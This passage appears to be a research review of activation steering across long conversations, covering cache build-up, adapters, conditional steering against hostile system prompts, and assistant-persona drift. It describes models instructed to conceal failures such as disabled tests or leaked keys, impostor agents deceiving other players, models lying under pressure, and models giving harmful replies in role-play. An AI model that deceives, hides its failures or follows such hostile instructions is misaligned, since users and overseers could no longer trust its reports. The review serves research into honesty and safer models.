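The researchers say that the rival steering methods degrade "under persistent KV caching", where the stored results for steered tokens stay in use for the rest of the conversation. Each new token can then pick up some of the steering applied to earlier tokens, on top of its own. The generated text adds to this effect. If the model writes "island", that word influences every layer at later tokens, including the layers below where the steering is applied. By the time the twentieth reply begins, the cache can hold 5,700 steered tokens, and each new token is still steered at full strength.

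How much the steering effect builds up depends on how much of it carries over from each token to the next. Suppose steering adds 4 to each token's projection, and half of the previous token's total increase carries over as well. The increase goes from 4 to 6, 7 and 7.5, and levels off at 8. If nine tenths carries over instead, it levels off at 40. A strength that looks safe on the first turn could therefore be far too high later.

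Language models tend to continue patterns in their context. If steering makes several sentences alike, the model becomes more likely to write another like them, and each new one strengthens the pattern.

This explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't show that the cache causes the loops. Every method kept its cache throughout, and the loops might have appeared even if only the text had carried over. A further test could check this by discarding the cache after each turn and having the model reread the transcript without steering. The researchers suggest that conversations longer than 20 turns may need a steering strength that decreases over time.

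### Editing the cache only once

Belitsky and colleagues avoid repeated pushes altogether. In their method, KV cache steering, the model first reads the prompt as usual. Then, at every layer, they add one vector to the key and another to the value stored for the prompt's last token:

K → K + c_k S_k and V → V + c_v S_v

The model writes its reply with no further edits. S_k and S_v are the average differences in keys and in values between two sets of prompts, one with worked examples that reason step by step and one with examples that give only the answer. The strengths c_k and c_v are set separately. Stored keys and values don't pass through any more layers, so edits don't accumulate across layers. Later tokens can attend to the edited entries but aren't steered directly.

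Belitsky and colleagues tested six models with up to 8 billion parameters on four reasoning benchmarks. Cache steering was more accurate than mean-difference steering in 19 of the 24 comparisons. It also lengthened Llama-3.1-8B's average answer from 156 tokens to 297, so a single edit to the cache can influence a few hundred tokens.

These were single replies, however. In a long conversation, thousands of later tokens would draw attention away from the one edited position, much as they can from a system prompt. Cache steering might therefore avoid degeneration, but its effect might fade. A developer could repeat the edit at the end of every user message, but that might bring back some of the build-up.

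### An adapter with a threshold for every token

In the second of the October tests, *DIAL* used a method that can vary its steering from token to token. The method trains an adapter, a small network attached to a frozen language model, to make the model behave as if it had read an instruction that isn't in its prompt.

The training target comes from the model itself. For each possible next token, let p₀ be its probability given the user's request alone and p₁ its probability when the prompt also contains the instruction. The target is proportional to

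p₀^(1−α) × p₁^α

At α = 1 this is the same as prompting, and at α = 2 it exaggerates the instruction's effect. Suppose an instruction to write like Shakespeare raises the probability of "thou" from 0.01 to 0.10 and lowers that of "you" from 0.30 to 0.15. With ordinary prompting, "you" is still more likely. At α = 2, "thou" gets a score of 0.10² / 0.01 = 1 and "you" gets 0.15² / 0.30 = 0.075, so "thou" is about 13 times as likely as "you". The researchers trained the adapter to reproduce these probabilities at many levels of α, using text that the steered model had written.

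At each token, the adapter takes in the current activation, the instruction and the 16 most recent edited activations, and produces a direction u and a threshold τ. If the activation's projection on u is already at or above τ, the adapter leaves it alone. Otherwise it adds just enough to reach the threshold:

h → h + (τ − projection)u

In the earlier example with honest and dishonest activations, a token at (1, −2) had a projection of −1 on the honesty direction. With a threshold of 3.4, the edit moves it 4.4 units along that direction to (3.64, 1.52). A token at (3, 2) stays where it is because its projection is already 3.4. The adapter then rescales the edited activation, in some models almost to its original length.

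This is a form of conditional steering in which the direction and threshold can change with every token. It should limit the build-up, because a token that already leans towards the concept needs a smaller push or none. The edits are also fairly small. The researchers steered Gemma-2-9B towards personas with a version of the adapter trained on more kinds of instruction. At α = 2, it edited 93% of tokens, and the average edit was about a tenth as long as the activation.

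### Ten unrelated requests

To test whether the effect lasts, the researchers used concepts that were not in the adapter's training data. For each concept, they joined ten separate requests into one conversation and kept all the replies in the context. Two LLM judges rated the replies from 0 to 2. DIAL steered every token at α = 2. For comparison, the researchers gave the instruction only in the first user message.

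The prompt lost most of its effect by the second turn. Its average concept score fell from 1.44 on the first turn to 0.64 on the second. By the tenth it was 0.20, close to the 0.16 scored by a model with no instruction. Over the same turns, DIAL's score fell from 1.55 to 1.13 and then 0.69. Some requests make a concept harder to express than others, so the researchers also gave the model each request on its own. Over turns 2 to 10, DIAL scored 0.65 lower in the conversation than on the same requests asked alone. This is fading, because the concept weakened while the adapter was still running at every token.

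The original adapter was trained only on single requests. The researchers trained another version with the same design, but placed one to four unrelated earlier turns before half of the requests. Its overall score, which also includes fluency and relevance, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the ten turns, while the original adapter's score fell to 0.75 by turn 10. So the fading came largely from the training data, and a developer can reduce it by using about three times as much computing for training. The new version also held up with nine earlier turns, although it was trained with at most four. But its training turns were 200 to 700 tokens long, so the test conversations may not have contained much more text than its training examples.

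Training on longer contexts wasn't enough by itself. The researchers trained a LoRA, a small set of changes to the model's weights, in the same way, but it relied on a line of text naming the concept to express. When that line appeared only once, the LoRA's overall score was 0.12 by turn 10. DIAL seems to have benefited from combining training on longer contexts with giving its adapter the concept again at every token.

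A developer can also repeat a prompt. When the researchers put the instruction in every user message, the prompt's concept score at turn 10 rose from 0.20 to 1.27 and its overall score rose from 0.25 to 1.34. The overall score was then far above the original adapter's 0.75 and about level with the version trained on longer contexts. Combining the repeated prompt with the original adapter gave the best scores, 1.62 for the concept and 1.47 overall. Most of steering's advantage in this test therefore came from comparing it with an instruction given only once. Adding steering to a good prompt still gives a modest gain, and steering alone has the convenience of keeping the instruction out of the conversation.

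### Why the two tests ended differently

In the Qwen test, the steered model kept expressing the concept but became less fluent, while in the DIAL test the concept itself faded. The questions probably explain part of this difference. The Qwen follow-ups referred to earlier replies, many of which already contained the concept, and this helped carry it forward. Each DIAL request started something new. The results from prompting also fit this explanation, since the prompt's score fell by 20 points over twenty turns in the Qwen test and by more than half in a single turn in the DIAL test. However, the DIAL prompt was in a user message, so the model may have taken it to apply only to that message.

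The scoring also matters, because an average on a scale from 0 to 2 shows when a concept is getting weaker, while a pass mark of 1 does not. The size of the edit may also contribute. Contrastive covariance steering adds a vector at least half as long as the activation whether or not the token needs it, which favours keeping the concept over the quality of the text. A long context may outweigh DIAL's smaller edits more easily. But the models, concepts and conversations all differ, so only a test of both methods on the same conversations could show which one's effect lasts longer.

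### Storing a reminder outside the conversation

In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a method between a prompt and a cache edit. They turned a written reminder, such as a description of a style, into keys and values and attached them to a few selected layers. The model could attend to the reminder at those layers, but the text never appeared in the conversation.

Two features should help the reminder last. The stored keys carry no fixed position, so the reminder doesn't get further away as the conversation grows. Liu and colleagues also correct for length when they divide attention between the reminder and the conversation. If a 20-entry reminder and a 2,000-token conversation are equally relevant on average, ordinary attention would give the reminder about 1% of the weight. The correction raises this to half, before any further adjustment.

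The test used 204 dialogues in which the desired style changed partway through. They came from 34 scenarios, each with two versions at each of three lengths (8, 16 and 24 turns). The alignment score is the judged strength of the new style minus that of the old one. The prompt baseline could be given guidance only at the start. The table gives the alignment score, with the judged quality of the text in brackets.

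| Model and length | Prompt at the start | Mean-difference vector | Memory Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, all lengths | 0.44 (8.54) | 0.53 (8.44) | 0.82 (7.75) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 24 turns | 0.34 (8.54) | 0.50 (8.37) | 0.65 (7.80) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all lengths | 1.18 (7.58) | 1.55 (7.34) | 1.52 (7.00) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 24 turns | 0.96 (7.76) | 1.38 (7.43) | 1.34 (7.03) |

Memory Inception changed the style most on Qwen, while the mean-difference vector did slightly better on Llama. All three methods did worse in the 24-turn dialogues than on average, and Memory Inception lowered quality the most in both models. Text steered with the mean-difference vector had collapsed into loops in the 20-turn test, but here its quality stayed close to that of the prompt, so long conversations don't always ruin text steered in this way. The prompt was at a disadvantage, though, because a developer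 could add a new instruction when the style should change, and the DIAL results suggest this would work well.

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues placed a long history in the opposite style before the conversation. On Qwen, all the methods weakened as this history grew, and Memory Inception weakened least. For the two hardest styles, dismissive and anxious, the prompt's effect dropped sharply, while the mean-difference vector's effect weakened less. Steering can therefore keep more of its effect against contrary text than a prompt placed before that text.

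### When a model resists steering within one reply

Context can also work against steering within a single reply. In experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off a steered reply and started again, and this improved its answer in 3.8% of all steered replies. The main experiments took their steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features. Contrastive vectors made from Wikipedia text gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on one kind of vector.

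The model restarts mostly in reaction to the off-topic text, but what it writes after restarting is relevant to longer conversations. In 447 cases of self-correction, McKenzie and colleagues scored how well the steered model stuck to the question afterwards. That text scored 54.5, compared with 30.4 when the model continued an on-topic opening written without steering and 8.7 when it had no earlier text to build on. Some of the gap between 30.4 and 54.5 may come from selection, if the 447 cases were ones in which the correction had worked. Even so, the rise from 8.7 to 30.4 shows that on-topic text in the context weakens steering towards something else. The same could happen across turns, with each reply that returns to the user's question making the next one harder to steer.

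Fading is a loss of the steered behaviour in later turns. The restarts don't count as fading because they happen within one reply, and the experiments had no later turns. They also depend on unusual conditions. The steering was off topic, and the researchers set its strength for each concept so that first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. Stronger steering produced repetition instead of corrections, even with a repetition penalty. Steering with a vector for patience or honesty would usually give the model less to correct, since a patient answer can still be on topic.

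The effect of steering would more likely fade gradually across turns, but these experiments could not measure a gradual return to the question because the judge counted only explicit restarts. McKenzie and colleagues also tried a broader judge, but they did not use its figures because it gave its top-scoring samples an average of 8.2, where humans gave 3.3. They also found that the prompt can make resistance much more common. When they told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the share of replies with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. A developer who combines steering with a system prompt should check that the prompt doesn't tell the model to undo the steering.

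## Keeping a model honest and compassionate against hostile instructions

Steering is harder when the system prompt calls for the opposite behaviour, such as hiding a failure or brushing off a user in distress. The tests with concepts such as islands and mathematics included no opposing instructions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, by Niklas Herbster and colleagues, tests whether steering can counteract such a prompt over five or ten turns. The July 2026 version covers Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. The hostile prompts stand in for other causes of bad behaviour, including training faults that a developer hasn't noticed.

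### Three ways to correct a token

To find a direction for honesty, the researchers had the model answer the same questions under two system prompts, one with instructions to be truthful and the other with instructions to deceive. They averaged the activations over each reply and trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to separate the honest averages from the dishonest ones. The classifier gives a direction, which on Llama is almost the same as the mean-difference vector, and a threshold, which is the projection at which a reply is equally likely to be honest or dishonest.

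Let u be the direction, scaled to a length of 1, and let ρ be a token's projection on it. The threshold is m, and g is the gap between the average honest and dishonest projections. Herbster and colleagues compared three methods:

- Fixed: h → h + αgu, for every token
- Target: h → h + (s − ρ)u, only if ρ < m
- Mirror: h → h + 2α(m − ρ)u, only if ρ < m

The fixed method is ordinary steering. The target method moves a token to a chosen projection s, α standard deviations above the honest average. The mirror method moves a token to the other side of the threshold, at the same distance when α = 1 and further away when α is larger.

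Suppose the threshold is 0, the target is 2.5 and the fixed push is 3. The target method adds 3.5 to a token at −1, and the full mirror adds 2. Both leave a token at +1 unchanged, but the fixed method pushes it to 4.

| Projection before steering | Fixed | Target | Full mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| +1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The target and mirror methods are both forms of conditional steering, but they treat a token just below the threshold very differently. The target method moves a token at −0.1 by 2.6, past the token that started at +1, while the mirror moves it by only 0.2. (Activation capping, a milder relative of the target method, would move it just to the threshold.)

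The experiments used much larger strengths than this example. For honesty on Llama, the fixed push was four times the gap between the honest and dishonest averages, and the target was 36 standard deviations above the honest average. That distance is smaller than it sounds, because the standard deviations describe averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens, but the target is still far beyond a typical honest reply.

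### Undoing the prompt in a single reply

An LLM judge, GPT-oss-120B, scored replies from 0 to 100 for the trait and separately for coherence. For each method, the researchers chose the layer and strength that gave the highest trait score while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its normal level. The table shows the trait scores when they steered every token, including the prompt. The scores in brackets are for steering only the reply tokens.

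| | Llama, honesty | Llama, compassion | Qwen, honesty | Qwen, compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 81 | 94 | 83 |
| Hostile prompt, no steering | 24 | 25 | 31 | 20 |
| Hostile prompt, fixed | 75 (38) | 78 (62) | 80 (45) | 71 (60) |
| Hostile prompt, target | 77 (42) | 75 (62) | 66 (47) | 77 (58) |
| Hostile prompt, mirror | 62 (42) | 71 (62) | 54 (39) | 78 (58) |

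Steering restored most of the compassion in both models. It was less reliable for honesty, where the mirror method recovered about half of the lost honesty in Llama and a little over a third in Qwen.

Much of the effect on honesty seems to come from steering the prompt, judging by the figures in brackets. On Llama, the fixed method raised honesty by 51 points when it steered every token, but by 14 when it steered only the reply. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering weakens the hostile instruction as the model reads it.

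If so, this should help steering last through a conversation, because the system prompt stays in the cache and the model would attend to a weakened version of the instruction in every later turn. This benefit is separate from any build-up of steering in the cache. Success against a hostile prompt may then overstate how well steering would work against dishonesty with another cause, because there would be no hostile text to weaken.

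### Five turns of questions and ten turns of distress

In the conversation tests, two copies of the same model talked to each other. One played the assistant and was given the hostile system prompt and the steering. The other played the user, without steering.

To test honesty, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios in which the assistant was supposed to conceal a failure. Some were software failures, such as publishing a secret access key or disabling failing tests, and others were famous scandals, such as Volkswagen's emissions software and Theranos. The hostile prompt told the model to admit as little as possible, so omissions counted as dishonest. In each of five turns, the user asked about one concealed part of the failure and pressed harder if the assistant played it down. To test compassion, the researchers ran 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who was distressed and looking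 for support.

They measured repetition across turns in two ways. The first, sentence reuse, is the share of sentences in a reply that closely resemble one from an earlier reply. A small language model converts each sentence to a vector, and a sentence counts as reused if its cosine similarity to an earlier one is above 0.8 (identical vectors score 1). This can detect a repeated thought even when a few words have changed.

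The second measure, which detects repeated wording, is the share of distinct four-token sequences in a reply that also appeared in an earlier one. Suppose one reply is "I am so sorry you feel this way" and the next is "I am so sorry you are hurting". If each word is one token, the second reply has four such sequences. Two of them, "I am so sorry" and "am so sorry you", appeared in the first reply, so the score is 50%.

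Both measures tend to rise as a conversation gets longer, even if the model's habits stay the same. If every reply has ten sentences, a sentence in the second reply has ten chances to match an earlier one, while a sentence in the tenth has 90. So any comparison has to include unsteered conversations of the same length.

All three methods restored both traits across the conversations. In the compassion conversations, however, replies became less coherent under fixed steering, which also produced the most repetition. The share of four-token sequences repeated within a single reply rose from about 4% to about 18% with this method.

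The first version of the paper, from April 2026, gives approximate figures for a smaller test with 20 compassion conversations on Llama:

| | Compassion, first → last turn | Coherence | Sentence reuse by the last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassionate prompt, no steering | 80 → 75 | above 85 | 45% |
| Hostile prompt, fixed | 79 → 75 | 90 → 70 | 85% |
| Hostile prompt, target | 75 → 75 | above 85 | 60% |
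| Hostile prompt, mirror | 70 → 55 | above 85 | 40% |

Under the fixed method, the model's output degenerated, as it did under mean-difference steering in the twenty-turn concept test. Under the mirror method, the steering effect faded instead. The model repeated itself least, but its compassion score fell by 15 points, compared with 5 for the unsteered model with a compassionate prompt. Under the target method, the compassion score held steady, and the model repeated itself moderately more than the unsteered model did. Each method was tested on only 20 conversations, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

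By the last turn, the fixed method's compassion score was as high as the unsteered model's, even though about 85% of its sentences closely resembled earlier ones. The score was based only on the user's latest message and the reply to it, so it didn't account for the same consolation being repeated several times, and a high score didn't mean the conversation as a whole was good.

The April version also had a different honesty test, in which the user made a new false claim in each of five turns. Honesty rose over the conversation to about 70 with all three methods. The unsteered model with the hostile prompt stayed below 8, so the rise was not due to the prompt wearing off by itself. Honesty may have risen because earlier honest replies in the context made later ones more likely.

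### The cost on ordinary requests

A developer who wants steering as a safeguard would leave it on all the time, so the researchers also steered the models on ordinary tasks. In one test, AlpacaEval, a judge compares the steered and unsteered models' replies to the same requests. A win rate of 0.5 means that steering made no difference.

For honesty on Llama, the mirror method had a win rate of about 0.42. The fixed and target methods each had a win rate of about 0.09, even though the target method leaves tokens above the threshold alone. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a post about the same work, explains that many tokens in ordinary replies fall near or below the honesty threshold. The target method treats them as dishonest and moves them all the way to the distant target. The mirror method barely moves tokens just below the threshold, such as the one at −0.1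 in the example.

The problem depends on the model and the trait. The target method preserved Llama's abilities when the trait was compassion. On Qwen, honesty steering with the same method changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by only about 0.6 points.

The researchers also tested a third trait, the absence of insults and abuse, which they had not used when developing the methods. On Llama, the target method's win rate stayed between 0.44 and 0.51 at every strength tested, and the mirror's between 0.49 and 0.53. The fixed method's win rate fell to 0.06 at the strength that best restored the trait. The researchers measured the trait and the win rate at slightly different layers. Conditional steering therefore usually lowers the win rate less, but a developer has to check the threshold for each model and trait. The researchers give only about a 40% chance that their approach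 can run all the time without such adjustments for each deployment.

### Honesty under pressure and in games

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models lie when someone pressures them to. It compares what a model asserts with what it believes, so a sincere mistake doesn't count as a lie. Larger models were more accurate on it but no more honest.

Without steering, Llama was honest in 53.6% of cases. Steering raised this to 81.2% with the target method, 77.1% with the fixed method and 75.5% with the mirror method. On Qwen, steering raised honesty from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%. The mirror method is probably the most useful to a developer on Llama, because the other two did so much damage to ordinary replies, and it still cut the share of dishonest replies by nearly half.

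The researchers next tried Among Us, a hidden-role game that language models can play in text. Most players are crewmates, who complete tasks around a map, while a few are impostors, who secretly eliminate crewmates. The players meet to discuss suspicions and vote on whom to eject. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that impostors have to deceive the others to survive. Herbster and colleagues steered two Llama impostors towards honesty and left the crewmates unsteered. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror.

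An impostor can also lose by playing badly. The researchers left out the fixed method so that they could attribute the change to honesty rather than worse play. But on Llama, the target method lowered the win rate on ordinary requests just as much as the fixed method did. Some of the rise to 95% may therefore come from weaker play, and the mirror's 80% is better evidence of honesty. The result on Qwen also supports the honesty explanation, because crewmates won far more often there too and the target method did little damage to that model. Steering the impostors along a random direction, with edits of the same size, would help separate the two causes.

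The game also requires less than honesty throughout a conversation, because an impostor can lose after giving itself away once. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of giving the impostor away, the chance of at least one giveaway in eight statements would be 94%. The crewmates would usually win, even though the impostor had kept up its deception in most of its statements.

A second game measures deception more directly. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had four agents choose among four rooms, one of which carried a points penalty for entering. Only one agent was told which room that was, and it could warn the others, mislead them or stay silent. The researchers, some of whom also worked on the Herbster paper, used Qwen3.6-27B as the informed agent. Steering with the target method reduced its rate of deception to 0%. A rival method, which trains a small adapter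 to favour honest answers while the researchers disturb its inputs, reduced the rate to 6%.

Each condition had 49 games, so 6% is three games and the difference could easily be chance. Casey and colleagues also report that, in earlier work, the trained adapter matched selective steering on MASK and Among Us and did less harm to the model's other abilities. A developer who can train the model may therefore have little reason to steer it instead, although steering is easy to switch off or adjust.

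### Why earlier tests found less

Earlier results for steering were less encouraging. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, reported that fine-tuning on honest answers raised honesty from 27% to 65%. According to the post *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, steering reduced dishonesty by only about 15% in that study, compared with about 60% for the target method on MASK. These percentages are not directly comparable because the Anthropic study used different models and tests.

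Herbster and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to which examples they used to make the vector and which layer they applied it to. They rebuilt their examples several times to cover different ways of being dishonest, and they tested every layer.

The two versions of their paper give some support to the first part. In April, steering raised Llama's MASK score from 51.4% to between 58.0% and 65.3%, a modest gain like those in earlier work. The later results were much better, although the best layer for the target and mirror methods was the same in both versions. This suggests that the examples caused the improvement, but the researchers may also have changed other things, such as the steering strengths. If they used MASK scores to choose between sets of examples, the later MASK result would also be a less independent test than it appears.

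Separate work also suggests that the choice of layer matters. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* describes a method that spreads steering over many layers, strongest at one depth and weaker on either side. On the MASK benchmark, six of seven models were more honest with this method than with no steering or single-layer steering. So steering may still work even if it has a weak effect at one layer.

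A third possible reason is that earlier researchers kept steering weak enough to protect ordinary replies, which would have made their gains smaller. Two of the three methods here achieved their gains on Llama while degrading ordinary replies more than most developers would accept.

Another concern is that the vector, which came from instructed lies, may partly represent whether the model is obeying a deceptive prompt. That would make it especially effective against such prompts. In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover worked with lies that models told without being instructed to. When he then instructed the models to keep deceiving, steering raised the share of honest replies from 0–7% to 77–99%.

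Herbster and colleagues also tested their vector on a version of Llama that had become broadly harmful after training on risky financial advice. This model was dishonest even without a hostile prompt because the training had changed its weights. Steering with the target method raised its honesty score on MASK from 46.2% to 79.4%, which suggests that the vector represents more than obedience to a prompt. But the steered model still gave harmful answers 24.2% of the time, down from 40.7% without steering.

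### From honest turns to a consistent account

We can learn little about long conversations from these results. Ten turns is short for a chatbot that someone relies on for emotional support. By the tenth turn of the April test, the mirror method's effect was already fading and the fixed method's text was getting worse, with no sign in the curves that either problem would stop there.

The simulated user was also a copy of the model it was talking to. It probably wrote in a similar style and may have repeated itself in similar ways, which could have increased repetition in the assistant's replies. In the honesty test, it followed a script, whereas a real user might change the subject, lose patience, or ask the model to follow its original instructions.

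One judge model scored honesty, compassion and coherence, and the researchers also used its scores to choose the steering strengths, so any bias in the judge could affect both the settings and the results. They checked the settings with two measures that didn't use the judge: how similar steered replies were to honest or compassionate ones, and how probable the text was under the unsteered model. Both favoured roughly the same layers and strengths, but these checks covered only single replies. In the conversations, the researchers also measured repetition and how far each reply lay from typical honest or compassionate replies along the steering direction. These measures didn't use the judge either, but they don't directly show whether a reply was honest or compassionate.

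The steered models' honest turns may not add up to a consistent account. Telling the whole truth in every turn would ensure consistency, because true statements can't contradict each other, but the steered models fell short of that. Llama's honesty scores under steering in single replies were between 62 and 77. In the scoring guide from the April version, 60 to 75 means partial disclosure and 90 or above means full disclosure.

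A model that discloses only part of what it did can contradict itself in ways that scoring each turn separately can miss. Suppose a model admits in its second reply that it disabled three failing tests. The user later asks who knew, and the model answers in its fifth reply that it told its manager about the one test it disabled. A judge checking the fifth reply for what the manager knew might well accept it without noticing that it contradicts the second.

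A rising score can also hide a contradiction. If the model denies a failure in the first turn and admits it in the third, its honesty has improved, but its two statements conflict. This is better for the user than continued denial if the model makes clear which statement was false.

The wider honesty tests have the same gap. In *Four Bridges*, Casey and colleagues classed a game as "mixed" if the informed agent behaved both honestly and dishonestly, and left mixed games out of the deception rate. A deception rate of 0% therefore doesn't by itself rule out an agent that warned one player and misled another. The April version of the Herbster paper came closer to measuring consistency. It used a stricter score on MASK, which required the model to stay honest under ten different prompts encouraging it to lie. Scores were lower on this measure, with and without steering. However, the measure tests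 whether a model stays honest under different kinds of pressure, and doesn't compare replies within one conversation.

Researchers could test whether the model's account stays consistent by asking about the same fact in the first and fifth turns, in different words, and having a judge with the full transcript look for conflicts. The baseline would be unsteered conversations with an honest prompt. Contradictions like the ones Adarsh and colleagues found within single steered replies could be especially common here, because a hostile prompt and an honesty vector push the model in opposite directions.

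## Holding a model to its assistant character

The honesty and compassion tests each steered towards one trait. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Christina Lu and colleagues tried to hold a model to its whole default character, the helpful assistant that replies when nobody has asked for a different one. They treat this assistant as one of many characters a language model can play. A model first learns to predict text of every kind, including the speech of pirates, therapists and ghosts. In post-training, developers then teach it to follow instructions and avoid harm, which makes the assistant its default character. Models drift from characters set by a system prompt, and Lu and colleagues asked whether they also drift from the assistant.

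### One direction from role-play to the assistant

The researchers worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had another model draw up 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and hive, and write five system prompts for each. Each of the three models then answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. One question was how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which a diplomat and a hothead would answer differently. An LLM judge marked each reply as fully in role, partly in role or not in role. The researchers averaged the activations over a role's replies to get a role vector.

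The researchers used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors varied most. In all three models, the first of these directions ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The models' default replies lay almost at the consultants' end, within 3% of the full range. On the next nine directions, the default replies lay well away from either end.

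The Assistant Axis is a mean-difference vector that closely matches this leading direction:

axis = (average activation in default replies) − (average of the fully in-role vectors)

In a toy model with two numbers per activation, suppose default replies average (6, 2) and there are three roles: an analyst at (5, 1), a pirate at (1, 4) and a ghost at (0, 1). The roles average (2, 2), and subtracting this from the default gives an axis of (4, 0), so only the first number affects the projection. The projections are 6 for the default, 5 for the analyst, 1 for the pirate and 0 for the ghost. The pirate and the ghost are very different characters, but the axis places them close together. It measures how far a model is from the assistant and gives little information about which character has replaced it.

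Steering along the axis changed the models' behaviour as expected. When the researchers pushed Qwen away from the assistant and told it to act as an economist, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. When pushed further, the models often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing towards the assistant made them less likely to give harmful replies when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

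### Which conversations cause drift

To find out whether models leave the assistant character without such a push, Lu and colleagues simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI. For each domain, they wrote five user characters and generated 20 topics per character, which made 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. The tested model had no system prompt. Another model played the user, and the researchers repeated the experiment with three different models in that role. People read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

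For each reply, they averaged the model's activations and measured the average's projection on the axis. In coding and writing conversations, the projection fell slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. It fell much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user.

The curves are less reliable at later turns because each point averages only the conversations that lasted that long. A curve could fall partly because the steadier conversations ended sooner. Simulated users may also keep talking when real people would leave. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) found that simulators tend to behave like assistants. An unsteered simulator left 48% of its conversations, and steering it towards a user's role raised this to 67%.

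A lower projection on the axis isn't harmful in itself. *Many Are My Names* (2026) suggests that models may separate the assistant from role-play partly with the same internal mechanisms that separate an assistant's reply from a story. A model asked for a ghost story should presumably move along the axis.

Lu and colleagues tested the link with harm in two-turn conversations. The first turn gave the model one of the 275 roles and an innocent question, and the second asked a harmful question. The further the first reply lay from the assistant, the more often the second reply was harmful. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. First replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. The role itself also mattered, as the demon was more often harmful than the angel even though both lay at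 similar distances from the assistant.

### Accumulated change or a response to content

The falling curves could mean that each emotional message moves the model a little further from its assistant character. They could also mean that the model responds to whatever the user has just said, and that users say more emotional things as the conversation goes on.

The researchers tested this with about 15,000 user messages per model. They converted each message into a vector representing its meaning, then used regression to predict where the next reply would lie on the axis and, separately, how far it would move from the previous reply. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply moved (R² of 0.10).

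This is evidence against a simple kind of accumulation. If every sad message lowered the projection by 1, four in a row would take a model from 6 to 5, 4, 3 and then 2. The message would predict the change perfectly but the position badly, because similar messages would go with four different positions. Lu and colleagues found instead that the message predicted the position well but the change poorly.

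Suppose the latest message alone sets the position, at about 2 for grief and 6 for code. The change in position from the previous turn would also depend on the previous message, so the latest one would predict it less well. If successive messages were unrelated, the R² for the change would be about half that for the position, or 0.27 to 0.39. But people tend to stay on a subject, so the position changes little from turn to turn, and much of that change is noise. We might therefore expect an R² of 0.10 if models mostly respond to content.

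In one of the researchers' example conversations, the user's first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen's projection dropped as it gave unethical advice. When the user later asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, the projection returned to the assistant's range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the samples, although it had consistently complied before. Its compliance in the other half suggests that the original instruction still had some influence after the projection had recovered.

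Drift can still build up through the conversation, because each user message responds to the model's previous reply. If a warm reply draws out a more intimate message, which in turn draws out a warmer reply, the conversation will escalate even though each reply depends mainly on the latest message. The regression doesn't separate the effect of the latest message from that of the model's previous position, because it didn't include the previous position as a predictor. It also combined all four domains, so some of its success may come from differences between coding messages and emotional ones.

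A better test is to ask the same question at different points in a conversation. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ContextEcho* with 57 real coding sessions from 29 people, some of them more than 2,000 user turns long. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy a personal question, such as its favourite programming language, and discarded the copy so that the original session was unchanged. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure.

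The researchers tested one session on 23 models. On a scale from 0 to 3 for sounding like the default assistant, 17 of the models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after filler. A model that had denied having preferences might now name Python as its favourite language. The effect appeared in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and in other models. Among newer models that the researchers added later, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points, while GPT-6 barely changed.

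Across the 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first measurement and then declined slightly. Shuffled sessions and sessions on unrelated work caused similar shifts. The context therefore affects how the model answers the same question, but the effect seems to depend on the kind of text in the context rather than on a gradual build-up.

These results may be compatible with the stable coding conversations in the earlier study, even though Ding and colleagues also found the shift in Qwen 3 32B. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask about the model itself. A model could sound like its usual self on the task and still answer questions about itself differently. The size of the shift is uncertain. On the full set of sessions, the main judge found an average shift of 0.165 points for Claude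 Sonnet 5, but the combined scores of two judges showed almost none. In the 23-model test, every model read a transcript written by Claude, so some may have copied its style.

The user's personality matters as well as the subject. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* tracked Gemma 2 27B's activations in 2,940 simulated conversations with users who had contrasting styles, such as ironic and diplomatic. The model took on the user's style without being asked. The average activation scores for contrasting users were 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, even the smallest gap would put about 95% of conversations on the expected side of the midpoint between the two averages. Features of the text and an LLM judge's assessments also showed the shift.

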